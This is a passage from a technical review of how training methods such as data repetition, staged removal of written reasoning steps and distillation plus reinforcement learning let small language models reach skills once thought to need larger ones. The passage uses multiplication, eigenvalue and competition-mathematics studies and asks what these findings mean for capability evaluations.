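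They also tested small transformers on a recall task. The model reads a list of paired symbols, then sees the first symbol of one pair again and has to give the second. Repeating the relevant symbol within a list made learning up to about four times faster. Asking about two particular symbols more often across the whole dataset, which is closer to what Charton and Kempe did, made learning up to about twice as fast. Too much repetition led to overfitting. For instance, if the relevant symbol recurs too often in a list, the model can learn to answer with the most frequent value, which fails on ordinary lists. Even without overfitting, the advantage was temporary in their analysis, and varied data eventually did better.

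A twofold speed-up is too small to explain the modular multiplication results, in which models trained on fresh data still failed after more than three times the training that repeated-data models needed. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Less Data, Faster Training*. Any small random sample contains accidental correlations, which are stronger in smaller samples. In the networks the team analysed, these correlations make the output layer grow quickly early in training. A larger output layer passes stronger gradients back to the input layer, which has to learn the useful features.

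To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a network on a small set with random labels, then on a large set with correct ones. The random labels contained no information about the task, yet they sped up learning about as much as correct labels did. They could also shrink, and sometimes remove, the advantage of small datasets by changing the scale of the initial parameters or each layer's learning rate. This fits Charton and Kempe's finding that random examples are usually good enough. It doesn't explain why separate batches failed, since Liu and colleagues did well by training on a small set and then a larger one.

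In both accounts, repetition helps a network find a solution it could already represent. The four runs that reached 99% show that four layers can compute the eigenvalues of a 10×10 matrix. Charton's eight-layer requirement therefore reflected how hard the task was to learn from fresh matrices of a single size. Liu and colleagues found that small datasets helped most in narrow networks and on harder tasks. If that holds more widely, tests that train models on fresh data will underestimate small models the most.

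### Repetition in language-model pretraining

Most evidence from language models, by contrast, suggests that repeating training data hurts performance. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on mostly unique text plus a small repeated portion. A moderate number of repeats did surprisingly large damage, while a few or very many did little. When 3% of the data was repeated the most harmful number of times, models copied earlier text only as well as models about a third smaller would have without repetition. The effect on overall loss was equivalent to reducing model size by at most 15%.

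The sparse-attention account does not easily explain why repetition damages copying, because copying depends on the same kind of attention as the recall task. A model that has memorised a document can predict its next word without attending to earlier text, so heavy repetition may weaken the model's tendency to do so.

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with newer methods. The researchers trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. In each run with repetition, 90% of the tokens came from documents seen once and 10% from a smaller pool of repeated documents. This is close to two-set training with p = 0.1, including the random mixing of repeated and unrepeated text. They kept the 10% share fixed and varied the number of repeats from a few to 20,000, shrinking the pool as the repeats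 increased.

Loss was again highest at an intermediate number of repeats. For the 344-million-parameter model, the estimated peak was at about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens. The paper's explanation is that a tiny pool takes little capacity to memorise, and a few repeats of a large pool have little influence. In between, the pool is repeated often enough for the model to start memorising it, but is too large to memorise without using much capacity.

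"Destroys" in the title overstates the damage, as the worst settings raised the loss by between 1% and 4%. But loss falls so slowly with compute that, at its worst, the largest model did only as well as a model without repetition would have done with about two-thirds of the compute. That estimate depends on a curve fitted to six runs, and the researchers trained only one model per setting, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact figure.

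Mild repetition of a whole dataset is less harmful. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite work by Niklas Muennighoff and others in which up to about four passes were nearly as good as fresh text. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found that the harm from repetition grows more than proportionally with both the number of repeats and the ratio of model size to unique data. For a given dataset, a small model can therefore train on more repeats with less harm than a large one.

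These studies don't contradict the experiments on mathematics. They mostly measured average loss on text, which can get worse while a model improves at one narrow task. Modular multiplication examples also all follow a single rule, whereas memorising one web page teaches a model little about the next. Liu and colleagues don't expect ordinary web text to show the benefit, because it lacks such clear structure and already contains many duplicates. They think formal reasoning is more likely to show it.

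### Repetition in fine-tuning

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) did find a benefit from repeating examples during fine-tuning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, they trained pretrained models on worked solutions with long written reasoning. Every run in their main comparison had 51,200 updates, each on one example. They averaged scores on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Olmo3-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 17% after one pass through 51,200 solutions and 39% after 32 passes through 1,600. They had chosen the learning rate that worked best for a single pass, so the comparison didn't favour repetition.

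Part of the gain came from the models learning to finish their answers within the length limit. They finished only 24% after one pass and 89% after 32, and unfinished answers count as wrong. Training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer also worked about as well as training on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the model already had from pretraining. If so, their result is about elicitation and doesn't show that repetition can teach a language model a skill it lacks, although repetition did teach the eigenvalue models a new skill.

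Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, got a similar result with a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B. With the same amount of training, the model scored 61.7% on the 2024 AIME after eight passes through 2,500 solutions, and 48.0% after one pass through 20,000. Variety still had value, since eight passes through all 20,000 raised the score to 66.0%, though this took eight times as much training. When they doubled the usual learning rate, held it constant throughout training, and doubled the number of passes, even mathematics scores eventually fell. Weaker models gained little from the same solutions and sometimes got worse at mathematics, so repetition did not remove the need for a capable starting model.

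### How far the results carry over

Repetition is most likely to help when many examples follow one rule that a model is slow to find. It does harm when the model uses its capacity to memorise material that teaches it little else. There is now evidence of a benefit both in 22-million-parameter networks and in fine-tuning models with up to 14 billion parameters. The mathematics experiments provide the only evidence, and it is indirect, for the stronger claim that repetition during pretraining lets a small language model learn a skill thought to need a larger one.

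Kopiczko and colleagues' results show how much repetition can change a comparison between model sizes. After one pass through 51,200 solutions, Qwen3-8B averaged 15.0% and Qwen3-4B averaged 8.4%. With eight passes through 6,400 solutions, which takes the same number of updates, Qwen3-4B reached 29.1%, nearly twice the larger model's single-pass score. Qwen3-8B did best with 16 passes, at 37.6%. The larger model still scored higher when each used its best schedule, but an evaluator who tried only a single pass would have badly underestimated both.

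The right number of passes depends on the model. Qwen3-4B fell back to 12.4% after 128 passes through a small training set, while Olmo3-7B stayed at about 38%. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to find out what it could do should therefore try several schedules, since too few or too many passes can make a capable model look weak.

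## A change in the order of training data: long multiplication without written steps

Charton and Kempe got small networks past an apparent size limit by repeating training examples. Other researchers have done the same for long multiplication by changing the order of the training material. They also examined the networks' internals to see what ordinary training had missed.

The task is to give the product of two long numbers without writing anything down first. Multiplication is much easier for models when they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. A ceiling on direct answers is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do when it writes out the steps, but the task is still a clear test of whether size explains a failure.

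### An apparent ceiling on direct answers

Arithmetic ability long seemed to depend on model size, as in the GPT-3 results that Wei and colleagues plotted. GPT-4 did better, but Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) found in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* that it got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right and only 5% of four-digit by four-digit (4×4) products.

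Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) state the ceiling most strongly. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, they write that models such as GPT-4 and the 90-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 fail at 4×4-digit multiplication "even when explicitly fine-tuned on the task". The works they cite support a weaker claim. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) tested models with 7 and 13 billion parameters without fine-tuning them. The fine-tuned model, from *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), has 2 billion parameters and got 95% of 4×4-digit products right.

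In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model became nearly perfect at multiplying numbers of the lengths in its training data but failed on longer ones. The training data didn't include products of two four-digit numbers, so the study tested whether the skill carries over to longer numbers. Large models clearly failed when researchers only prompted them, but none of these studies shows that a large model fails after training on the task itself.

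Among models that were trained on the task, accuracy seemed to depend heavily on size. Yang and colleagues' MathGLM models correctly multiplied two 5-digit numbers 56% of the time at 100 million parameters, 60% at 500 million and 90% at 2 billion. An evaluator could easily have concluded that the task needs a model with at least a billion parameters.

### Deleting the steps a few at a time

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 Small to multiply two five-digit numbers with 95% accuracy. The model has about 120 million parameters and the same design as the one in the grammar study. They first trained it to write out every step, then deleted the steps from the training examples a few tokens at a time until only the question and the answer were left. This is a form of implicit chain of thought, in which a model learns from written steps but doesn't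 write any when it answers.

Their example is 12 × 34. The written steps are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. All numbers appear with the units digit first, because carries run in that direction:

| Stage | Question | Steps the model must write | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 × 43 | 84 + 063 | 804 |
| 1 | 21 × 43 | 4 + 063 | 804 |
| 2 | 21 × 43 | + 063 | 804 |
| 3 | 21 × 43 | 063 | 804 |
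| 4 | 21 × 43 | 63 | 804 |
| 5 | 21 × 43 | 3 | 804 |
| 6 | 21 × 43 | (none) | 804 |

At each stage the model has to work out a little more internally, but it can still use the remaining written steps. Deng and colleagues deleted eight tokens of these steps after each pass through 808,000 examples. The steps for a 9×9 product take 246 tokens, so deleting them all took about 31 passes.

| Model | 4×4 | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 |
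|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, ordinary training, direct answer | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, staged deletion, direct answer | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small, trained to write the steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4, prompted, direct answer | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, prompted to write steps | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |

The comparison with GPT-4 is uneven because GPT-4 received five solved examples, while GPT-2 Small trained on hundreds of thousands. The fair comparison is between the first two rows, which show the same network with and without the staged deletion.

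Small changes to the training setup can make this method fail. On 7×7 products, training failed when Deng and colleagues deleted 16 tokens at a time instead of eight, and deleting from the end of the steps worked much worse than deleting from the beginning. At every deletion, they also had to reset the optimiser, the part of the training software that keeps a running record of past gradients. In one pair of 9×9 runs that differed only in random seed, only one solved the task.

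An earlier method had produced a size threshold that did not hold for this one. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), a model learned to imitate the internal activity of a teacher model that wrote out its steps. With the earlier method, GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, reached only 10% accuracy on 5×5 products, while GPT-2 Medium, which has 24, reached 96%.

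Even with staged deletion, GPT-2 Small couldn't multiply two 11-digit numbers without written steps, but the network's size doesn't explain this limit either. Shen and colleagues trained networks of the same size on products of mixed lengths, with no intermediate steps at any point, and changed only how they wrote the numbers. When the training numbers had up to five digits and were written in the usual format, accuracy on products of two 4-digit numbers was 8%. Writing the product with its units digit first raised accuracy to 28%, padding all numbers with zeros to the same length raised it to 73% alone, and both changes together raised it to 100%. With training numbers of up to 15 digits, a network of this size scored at least 99% on all products of numbers with up to 12 digits and 84% on products of two 15-digit numbers.

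### What ordinary training failed to learn

The smallest network Bai and colleagues found that could learn 4×4 multiplication through staged deletion had two layers and four attention heads, the units that determine which tokens the network draws on. It got 100% of products right with staged deletion, but about 1% with ordinary training on the same 80,800 problems.

The reason lies in how the digits of a product depend on each other. Number the digits of each factor from the units up, as a0, a1 and so on for one and b0, b1 for the other. Each digit of the product then comes from a column total:

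total(k) = sum of all a_i × b_j with i + j = k, plus the carry from column k − 1

The model writes the last digit of each column's total and carries the rest. For 12 × 34, column 0 is 2 × 4 = 8. Column 1 is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the model writes 0 and carries 1, and column 2 is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. When both numbers have four digits, column 3 needs four new products and a carry that depends on six earlier ones.

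With ordinary training, the network soon learned the units, the tens and the leading digit of the product, and later the hundreds, but never the four digits in between. When Bai and colleagues changed a single digit of the input, the network's predictions for these middle digits didn't change as they should have. Training more than four times as long made no difference.

In the successful network, first-layer attention heads each pick out a pair of digits, one from each factor, and store information about their product at the position of an earlier token. Before the network writes a digit, the second layer collects the stored products for that column. Bai and colleagues could also read the column total from the network's internal activity with a linear formula, which worked much worse on the network that failed.

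They then used the column total to fix ordinary training. They attached a linear readout to two of the second-layer heads and added a penalty for the squared difference between its output and the true column total:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average squared error on the column totals

Here λ sets the weight of the extra penalty. The two-layer network now got 99% of products right, although its training data contained no written steps.

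Bai and colleagues' claim that scaling doesn't help is too strong in general. They base it on a 12-layer network that also stayed at about 1% when trained in the ordinary way. With ten times as many examples and a pretrained starting point, ordinary training got GPT-2 Small to 29% on the same task and GPT-2 Medium to 76%. Greater size does help with 4×4 products, but it's an inefficient substitute for a better training signal.

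### Staged arithmetic with the steps left in

A curriculum can also order different kinds of problems. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained six-layer networks with about 10.6 million parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. The networks always wrote out their steps. They trained first on addition and subtraction, then on the multiplication table and long multiplication, and finally on long division.

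Kasliwal reports that division accuracy rose from 4% to 60% on development tests, but the result rests on 25 problems and the two figures come from different network designs. The conventional network rose from 4% to 56%, and a mixture-of-experts version from 20% to 60%. The format of the steps also changed. In the weaker runs the networks had to guess large multiples of the divisor, while in the better ones they brought down one digit at a time, as schoolchildren do. An earlier curriculum with the old format had left the conventional network at 4%, so the format clearly mattered. No run tried the new format without a curriculum, so the curriculum's own contribution is unknown.

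Results were more mixed on a larger test of 4,000 problems, 1,000 of them division. The conventional network got 86.7% of divisions by a single-digit number right but only 9.4% of those by a two-digit number, or 32.6% of all divisions. After another 20,000 training steps, its score on single-digit divisors had fallen to zero. Training had reached the end of the file and started again from addition and subtraction, which overwrote what the network had learned about division, much as common tasks erased rare ones in Huang and colleagues' narrow models. An evaluator with only the final version would have concluded that a network of this size can't divide.

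Multiplication accuracy never got above 11.2%. For 983 × 43, the network computed all six partial products correctly but added them up to 43,992 instead of 42,269. Kasliwal thinks that adding so many numbers at once is too much for six layers and suggests adding them in pairs, but hasn't tested this. Depth may not be the obstacle, because Bai and colleagues' two-layer network combined 16 digit products without writing any of them down, although that network used an easier format, with one token per digit and the units first.

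### What a network can represent and what training finds

A network can represent a solution if some setting of its parameters would compute it, but training may never reach that setting. Staged deletion showed that GPT-2 Small could represent 9×9 multiplication, yet ordinary training left it at 0% accuracy.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with a simpler task, parity, which asks whether a list of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A shallow transformer can represent the answer for a list of any length. But when only a quarter of the examples showed the steps, networks trained on 50-bit lists still did no better than chance after about ten million examples. A short round of reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to 100%. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the initial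 failure to too few examples and rule out too few parameters or layers as the cause.

The networks had learned the worked method early on but rarely used it. Suppose a share p of the training examples show their steps. A bare answer is a single token, and half the time it matches the first token of a worked solution. After such a token, continuing with the steps is more likely than stopping only if p > (1 − p)/2, or p > 1/3. Below that, a network that always picks the most likely token stops early and guesses. Reinforcement learning makes worked answers more common because it rewards correct answers, and worked answers are nearly always correct while bare guesses are right only half the time. In a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that each round doubles the odds of a worked answer, so a share of 10% passes one third after three rounds.

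The same pattern appeared in multiplication. GPT-2 networks that had seen steps in only 10% or 25% of their examples scored close to zero, then reached 100% after reinforcement learning by writing out the steps. In some runs, random sampling had produced correct answers before reinforcement learning, about as often as worked examples appeared in the data. A test that took only the most likely answer would have missed this ability. Reinforcement learning still failed on 7×7 products with 10% worked examples, because none of the three runs had learned from the steps beforehand.

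All these remedies depend on people who already knew how to multiply. Staged deletion needs correct steps for every training example, and Bai and colleagues' extra signal needs the column totals. Shen and colleagues supplied no steps, but they reversed the digits because they knew which direction carries move. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* shows that, in theory, staged deletion can keep the large reduction in training examples that written steps provide. But staged deletion can't be used for a task if nobody can write good steps for it.

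The gains were smaller on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose steps vary between problems. Deng and colleagues' method raised GPT-2 Small's score from 13% to 30%, and that of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B from 38% to 51%. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, gained only three points, to 31%. All three did better when they wrote out their steps, and Mistral still scored well above GPT-2. A network of fixed depth can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, so some tasks may need written steps however the model is trained.

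A small model is therefore most likely to learn a dangerous task after a change in training method if people can break the task into reliable written steps. If the model fails after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, that is weak evidence that other training methods would fail too. The failure is stronger evidence if the evaluator also trained the model on worked steps, in several formats and with several seeds.

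### Current models, with and without tools

Multiplying without written steps is still hard for small general-purpose models, and their size is a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five open models on products of up to three digits by four. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8% right, ahead of the larger Qwen3.5-2B at 56.4% and Llama-3.2-3B at 25.0%. On 3×3 products, Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% right.

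Much larger models can now do the 4×4 task that GPT-4 failed. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports 90.6% accuracy for Qwen3.5-397B, which answered directly after seeing ten solved examples.

The length of the numbers hardly matters when a model can use tools. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on adding numbers of up to 100 digits. All of them became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, except Gemini 2.5 Pro when it could run code. The same should hold for multiplication, since a model with a calculator only has to enter the numbers and copy the result. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often use such tools for large calculations.

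## Competition mathematics with three billion parameters: VibeThinker-3B

Competition mathematics is much broader than the single narrow tasks that the eigenvalue and multiplication networks each learned. Many AI developers believed that a model needed tens or hundreds of billions of parameters to do it well. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion. In June 2026 a team at Sina Weibo, which runs a large Chinese social network, published VibeThinker-3B, which has 3 billion parameters and scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME. DeepSeek's later V3.2, the same size as R1, scored 94.2%.

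### Distillation and reinforcement learning in small models

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 compared distillation with reinforcement learning on a base model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% after fine-tuning on solutions written by R1. DeepSeek concluded that distillation works better for small models, and that reinforcement learning on them would take enormous compute and might still not match distillation. *Does Reasoning Require Scale?*, a blog post from February 2026, reports that distillation was also preferred for MobileLLM-R1, a model with 950 million parameters. MobileLLM-R1 scored 15.5% on AIME, while two larger models without special training in reasoning scored under 1%.

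A developer can also use both methods in turn. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, first distilled and then applied reinforcement learning to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, VibeThinker-1.5B. HMMT in this table is another competition for school students:

| Test | Base model, 1.5 billion | VibeThinker-1.5B | DeepSeek R1 (January 2025), 671 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 80.3% | 79.8% |
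| AIME 2025 | 4.3% | 74.4% | 70.0% |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.6% | 50.4% | 41.7% |

The base model's scores are better evidence about ceilings than the more widely noticed comparison with R1, because the base model and VibeThinker-1.5B have the same number of parameters. Post-training, which cost $7,800, accounts for the whole difference between their scores. An evaluator who had tested only the base model would have found almost no ability in competition mathematics or programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, the base model scored 0.0% and VibeThinker-1.5B scored 51.1%.

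Part of such a gain can come from a model adapting to a test's format. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that two base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family did much worse on a mathematics test when the questions came in the standard chat format. For one of them, much of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning only made up for this loss. But format alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 4% to 74%.

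Large models also gain from better training methods. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored 87.5% on AIME 2025 with no more parameters than the original.

### How Sina Weibo trained the 3-billion-parameter model

In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a longer version of the same recipe. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open Alibaba model specialised for code, and did not change its size or architecture.

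Xu and colleagues began with problems that had a trustworthy answer or, for programming, a set of tests. They rewrote these into many new problems and had stronger models solve each one several times. They treated the stronger models' most common answer to each new problem as the correct one. They kept several different solutions to the same problem and threw out those with wrong answers, code that failed its tests, or text that overlapped with the benchmarks.

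Fine-tuning then began with five passes through the full collection, which also included science questions, ordinary conversation and instructions. Two more passes used only hard problems, which had solutions of at least 5,000 tokens and which VibeThinker-1.5B had failed in at least six of eight attempts. The recipe therefore relies on the order of the training data, as staged deletion did for multiplication.

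During fine-tuning, the team saved copies of the model at intervals. For each subject, they chose the copy that produced the most valid solutions over several attempts, even if another copy was more accurate on the first attempt. They reasoned that reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. They then merged the parameters of the chosen copies into one model.

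In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts each problem several times and software checks the answers. Problems that the model solves about half the time get the most weight:

weight = e^(−γD), where D = p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)

Here p is the share of attempts that succeeded, D measures how far p is from one half, and γ sets how fast the weight falls as p moves away from one half. With γ = 1, a problem the model solves half the time has a weight of 1, and one it solves 90% of the time has a weight of 0.69. The model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, whatever their weight, because the method scores each attempt against the average for the same problem.

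The model trained on mathematics first, then code, then science. At the end of the mathematics stage, the team shifted some of the reward from long correct solutions to short ones. For example, if two correct solutions took 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, their rewards changed from 1 each to 1.2 and 0.8.

VibeThinker-1.5B had done better when Xu and colleagues started with a tight limit on solution length and relaxed it later. When they tried this with the 3-billion-parameter model, it lost some of its ability to reason at length and never fully recovered it, so they allowed 64,000 tokens from the start. They suspect that the early limit mainly removed bad reasoning from the smaller model but removed useful reasoning from the larger one, which had cleaner training data. The best length limit, like the best number of fine-tuning passes, depends on the model.

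Training on one subject after another can erase earlier skills, as it did with long division in Kasliwal's networks. Xu and colleagues addressed this with self-distillation. They collected correct solutions from the copies of the model saved after the mathematics, code and science stages, and fine-tuned a single model on the mixture. They prioritised solutions to which this model still assigned fairly low probability, since it had more to learn from them. A last round of reinforcement learning trained it to follow detailed instructions.

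### Results beside larger models

IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, OJBench has contest programming problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a selection of GPQA's science questions. All scores are percentages:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 41.0 | 28.7 | 5.2 | 41.7 |
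| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 73.6 | 46.2 | 14.4 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker-3B did far better than SmolLM3, which is the same size, and beat a model nearly five times larger on everything except the science questions. The ceiling for competition mathematics at 3 billion parameters is therefore higher than what a typical model of that size can do.

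The claim that VibeThinker-3B matches the largest models needs more care. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and both VibeThinker-3B and DeepSeek V3.2 solved about 28 on average. The test is too easy to separate models at this level. Gemini 3 Pro came last of the four highest scorers on AIME but first on the other three tests. On OJBench, where answers are just as easy to check as in mathematics, VibeThinker-3B trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 20 points. Xu and colleagues also took most of the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards, so differences of a point or two mean little.

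VibeThinker-3B's AIME 2026 score rose to 97.1% when the model solved each problem 32 times. For each solution, the model listed five key claims and tried to refute them, and solutions with more surviving claims got a larger vote on the final answer. A solution with four surviving claims got only a third of a full vote. The same procedure raised the IMO-AnswerBench score to 80.6%. *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, an online review of the work, points out that these scores used extra computation and should be kept separate from the ordinary ones. They are still useful to a safety evaluator because an attacker can run a small model many times.

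Even a single attempt at a very hard problem may need a limit of 60,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to WeiboAI, the developers' account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A short limit would make the model look much weaker than it is.

All of these tests consist of single questions, each with one answer to check. According to the review, the developers did not train the model to use tools or to work as a programming agent, and WeiboAI acknowledges faults in conversations with several turns. Breaking into a computer network takes many steps with tools, so the results are only indirect evidence about that task. The recipe also depends on automatic checks, which are often possible for attacks on programs but harder for advice about laboratory work.

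The model falls far below the training compute thresholds in current law. Pretraining 3 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, the largest number Wu and colleagues give for any Qwen model, would take about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold.

### Had the model seen the problems before?

A model can score well because the test was in its training data, or because it has practised on thousands of similar problems. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats both as contamination. It argues that after 10,000 problems of one kind, a model may solve the next by following a familiar pattern, with little of the reasoning the test was meant to measure. A safety evaluator has less reason to discount practice than memorised answers, because a model that has practised a dangerous task until it can do new cases has the capability, which memorising a test's answers doesn't provide.

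Memorisation is a concern with the Qwen2.5 family. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6% without seeing the full question. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed a fifth of the problems exactly, while Llama completed none. Neither completed any from the 2025 AIME, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models. VibeThinker-1.5B's lead over R1 on AIME 2024 is therefore less persuasive than its larger leads on the two 2025 competitions.

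Wu and colleagues did not test VibeThinker-3B's base model, but that model also predates the 2026 AIME, so only the post-training data could have contained those problems. Xu and colleagues removed samples that shared runs of words with the benchmarks. This filter catches copies but can miss reworded problems, and they reworded problems as part of their own method.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on models with up to 344 million parameters, pretrained on web text with copies of a mathematics test mixed in. Even with a single copy, a model did better than the fitted scaling law predicts for any amount of compute on clean text. But this advantage was fragile, and depended on how long the solutions were and how much randomness the researchers allowed in the choice of each token. Xu and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B with a fair amount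 of randomness, and its solutions are very long, so it is less likely to have recited whole solutions. It could still have memorised answers, since an AIME answer is just a whole number below 1,000.

The best evidence against memorisation comes from programming. Xu and colleagues ran the model on eight contests that the website LeetCode held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. Each contest had four problems, and the model made four attempts at each problem, for a total of 128 submissions. Of these, 123 passed every hidden test, compared with 128 for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

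According to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*, training had ended before the contests began. Xu and colleagues call the contests unseen, though they don't say when they stopped collecting data. But they published on 15 June, two weeks after the last contest, so they had little time to train on the later ones.

The contests are weaker evidence of how VibeThinker-3B ranks against other models. They included only 32 different problems, most of which were easy for every leading model. Four of VibeThinker-3B's five failures came in one contest, where seven other models also passed exactly 12 of 16 submissions, probably because they all failed the same problem. The ranking also conflicts with other tests. GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, passed only 98 submissions in the contests but beat VibeThinker-3B on both LiveCodeBench and OJBench.

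### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Xu and colleagues report no ablations, which are runs that leave out one stage to measure its effect. According to the online review, nobody can therefore tell how much of the gain came from the weighting formula, the reward for short solutions, self-distillation or the synthetic problems. Xu and colleagues also don't report how much computing they used in total. The published scores for VibeThinker-3B come from their own tests. Others can download the parameters and repeat those tests, but they can't repeat the training. WeiboAI says that it filtered and expanded public datasets to make the training data, and that it has no fixed date for releasing that data.

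Wu and colleagues show why it is risky to guess which training stage helped. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right, and its score on MATH-500 still rose, while Llama-3.1-8B gained little or got worse. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and only correct rewards helped steadily. Anyone who tested only on MATH-500 could have credited a training method that does not reliably help on unseen problems.

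Solutions generated by stronger models are the only ingredient that clearly came from outside the small model. Xu and colleagues don't name these stronger models. Users noticed that VibeThinker-3B's output sometimes identifies it as DeepSeek, and WeiboAI attributes this to open mathematics data of mixed origin. Some of that data probably came from DeepSeek's models.

This dependence limits how soon a small model can catch up. Someone must first build a model whose solutions are worth copying, and *Does Reasoning Require Scale?* points out that distillation can't pass on what the stronger model doesn't know. A ceiling on small models might therefore hold while only the largest models can do a task, then fail once the larger models' solutions become available. VibeThinker-1.5B overtook the first version of R1 within ten months of its release.

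The stronger model need not be a permanent upper limit, however. When Wu and colleagues trained their model with correct rewards on the new arithmetic problems, it exceeded the best results they could get from it before training, with no stronger model to copy. Reinforcement learning may have done the same for VibeThinker-3B, but there is no score from just before that stage to check this against.

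### Stored knowledge as a limit on small models

VibeThinker-3B trailed the largest models most on GPQA-Diamond, where it scored almost 22 points below Gemini 3 Pro. Thirty-two attempts per question raised its score only from 70.2% to 72.9%. Xu and colleagues explain this with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that reasoning fits into few parameters because it reuses a small set of procedures, such as searching, checking constraints and correcting errors, while broad knowledge needs many parameters because facts have much less in common.

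The paper's results support this hypothesis only in part. On GPQA-Diamond, Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, with 14 billion parameters, scored within a point of DeepSeek V3.2, and Qwen3.5-4B beat VibeThinker-3B by six points with only a third more parameters. SmolLM3 scored almost 29 points below VibeThinker-3B, which is the same size. The training recipe clearly matters a lot on this test, which requires reasoning as well as knowledge. The hypothesis also doesn't explain the gap on OJBench, where broad factual knowledge should matter little.

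Tests that measure knowledge more directly are better evidence for a limit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that factual recall at a given model size did not improve over almost three years. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) tested models on questions from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Accuracy rose gradually with the size of the model file, from 4.7 to 19 gigabytes, with no threshold below which it collapsed.

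*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measured how well 80 models compress 14 categories of text, which is a measure of how well they predict it. A curve based only on total parameter count accounted for 91.5% of the differences between models. Predicting text takes more than factual knowledge, but the result shows that size still closely tracks average performance. It is little help in estimating a model's AIME score.

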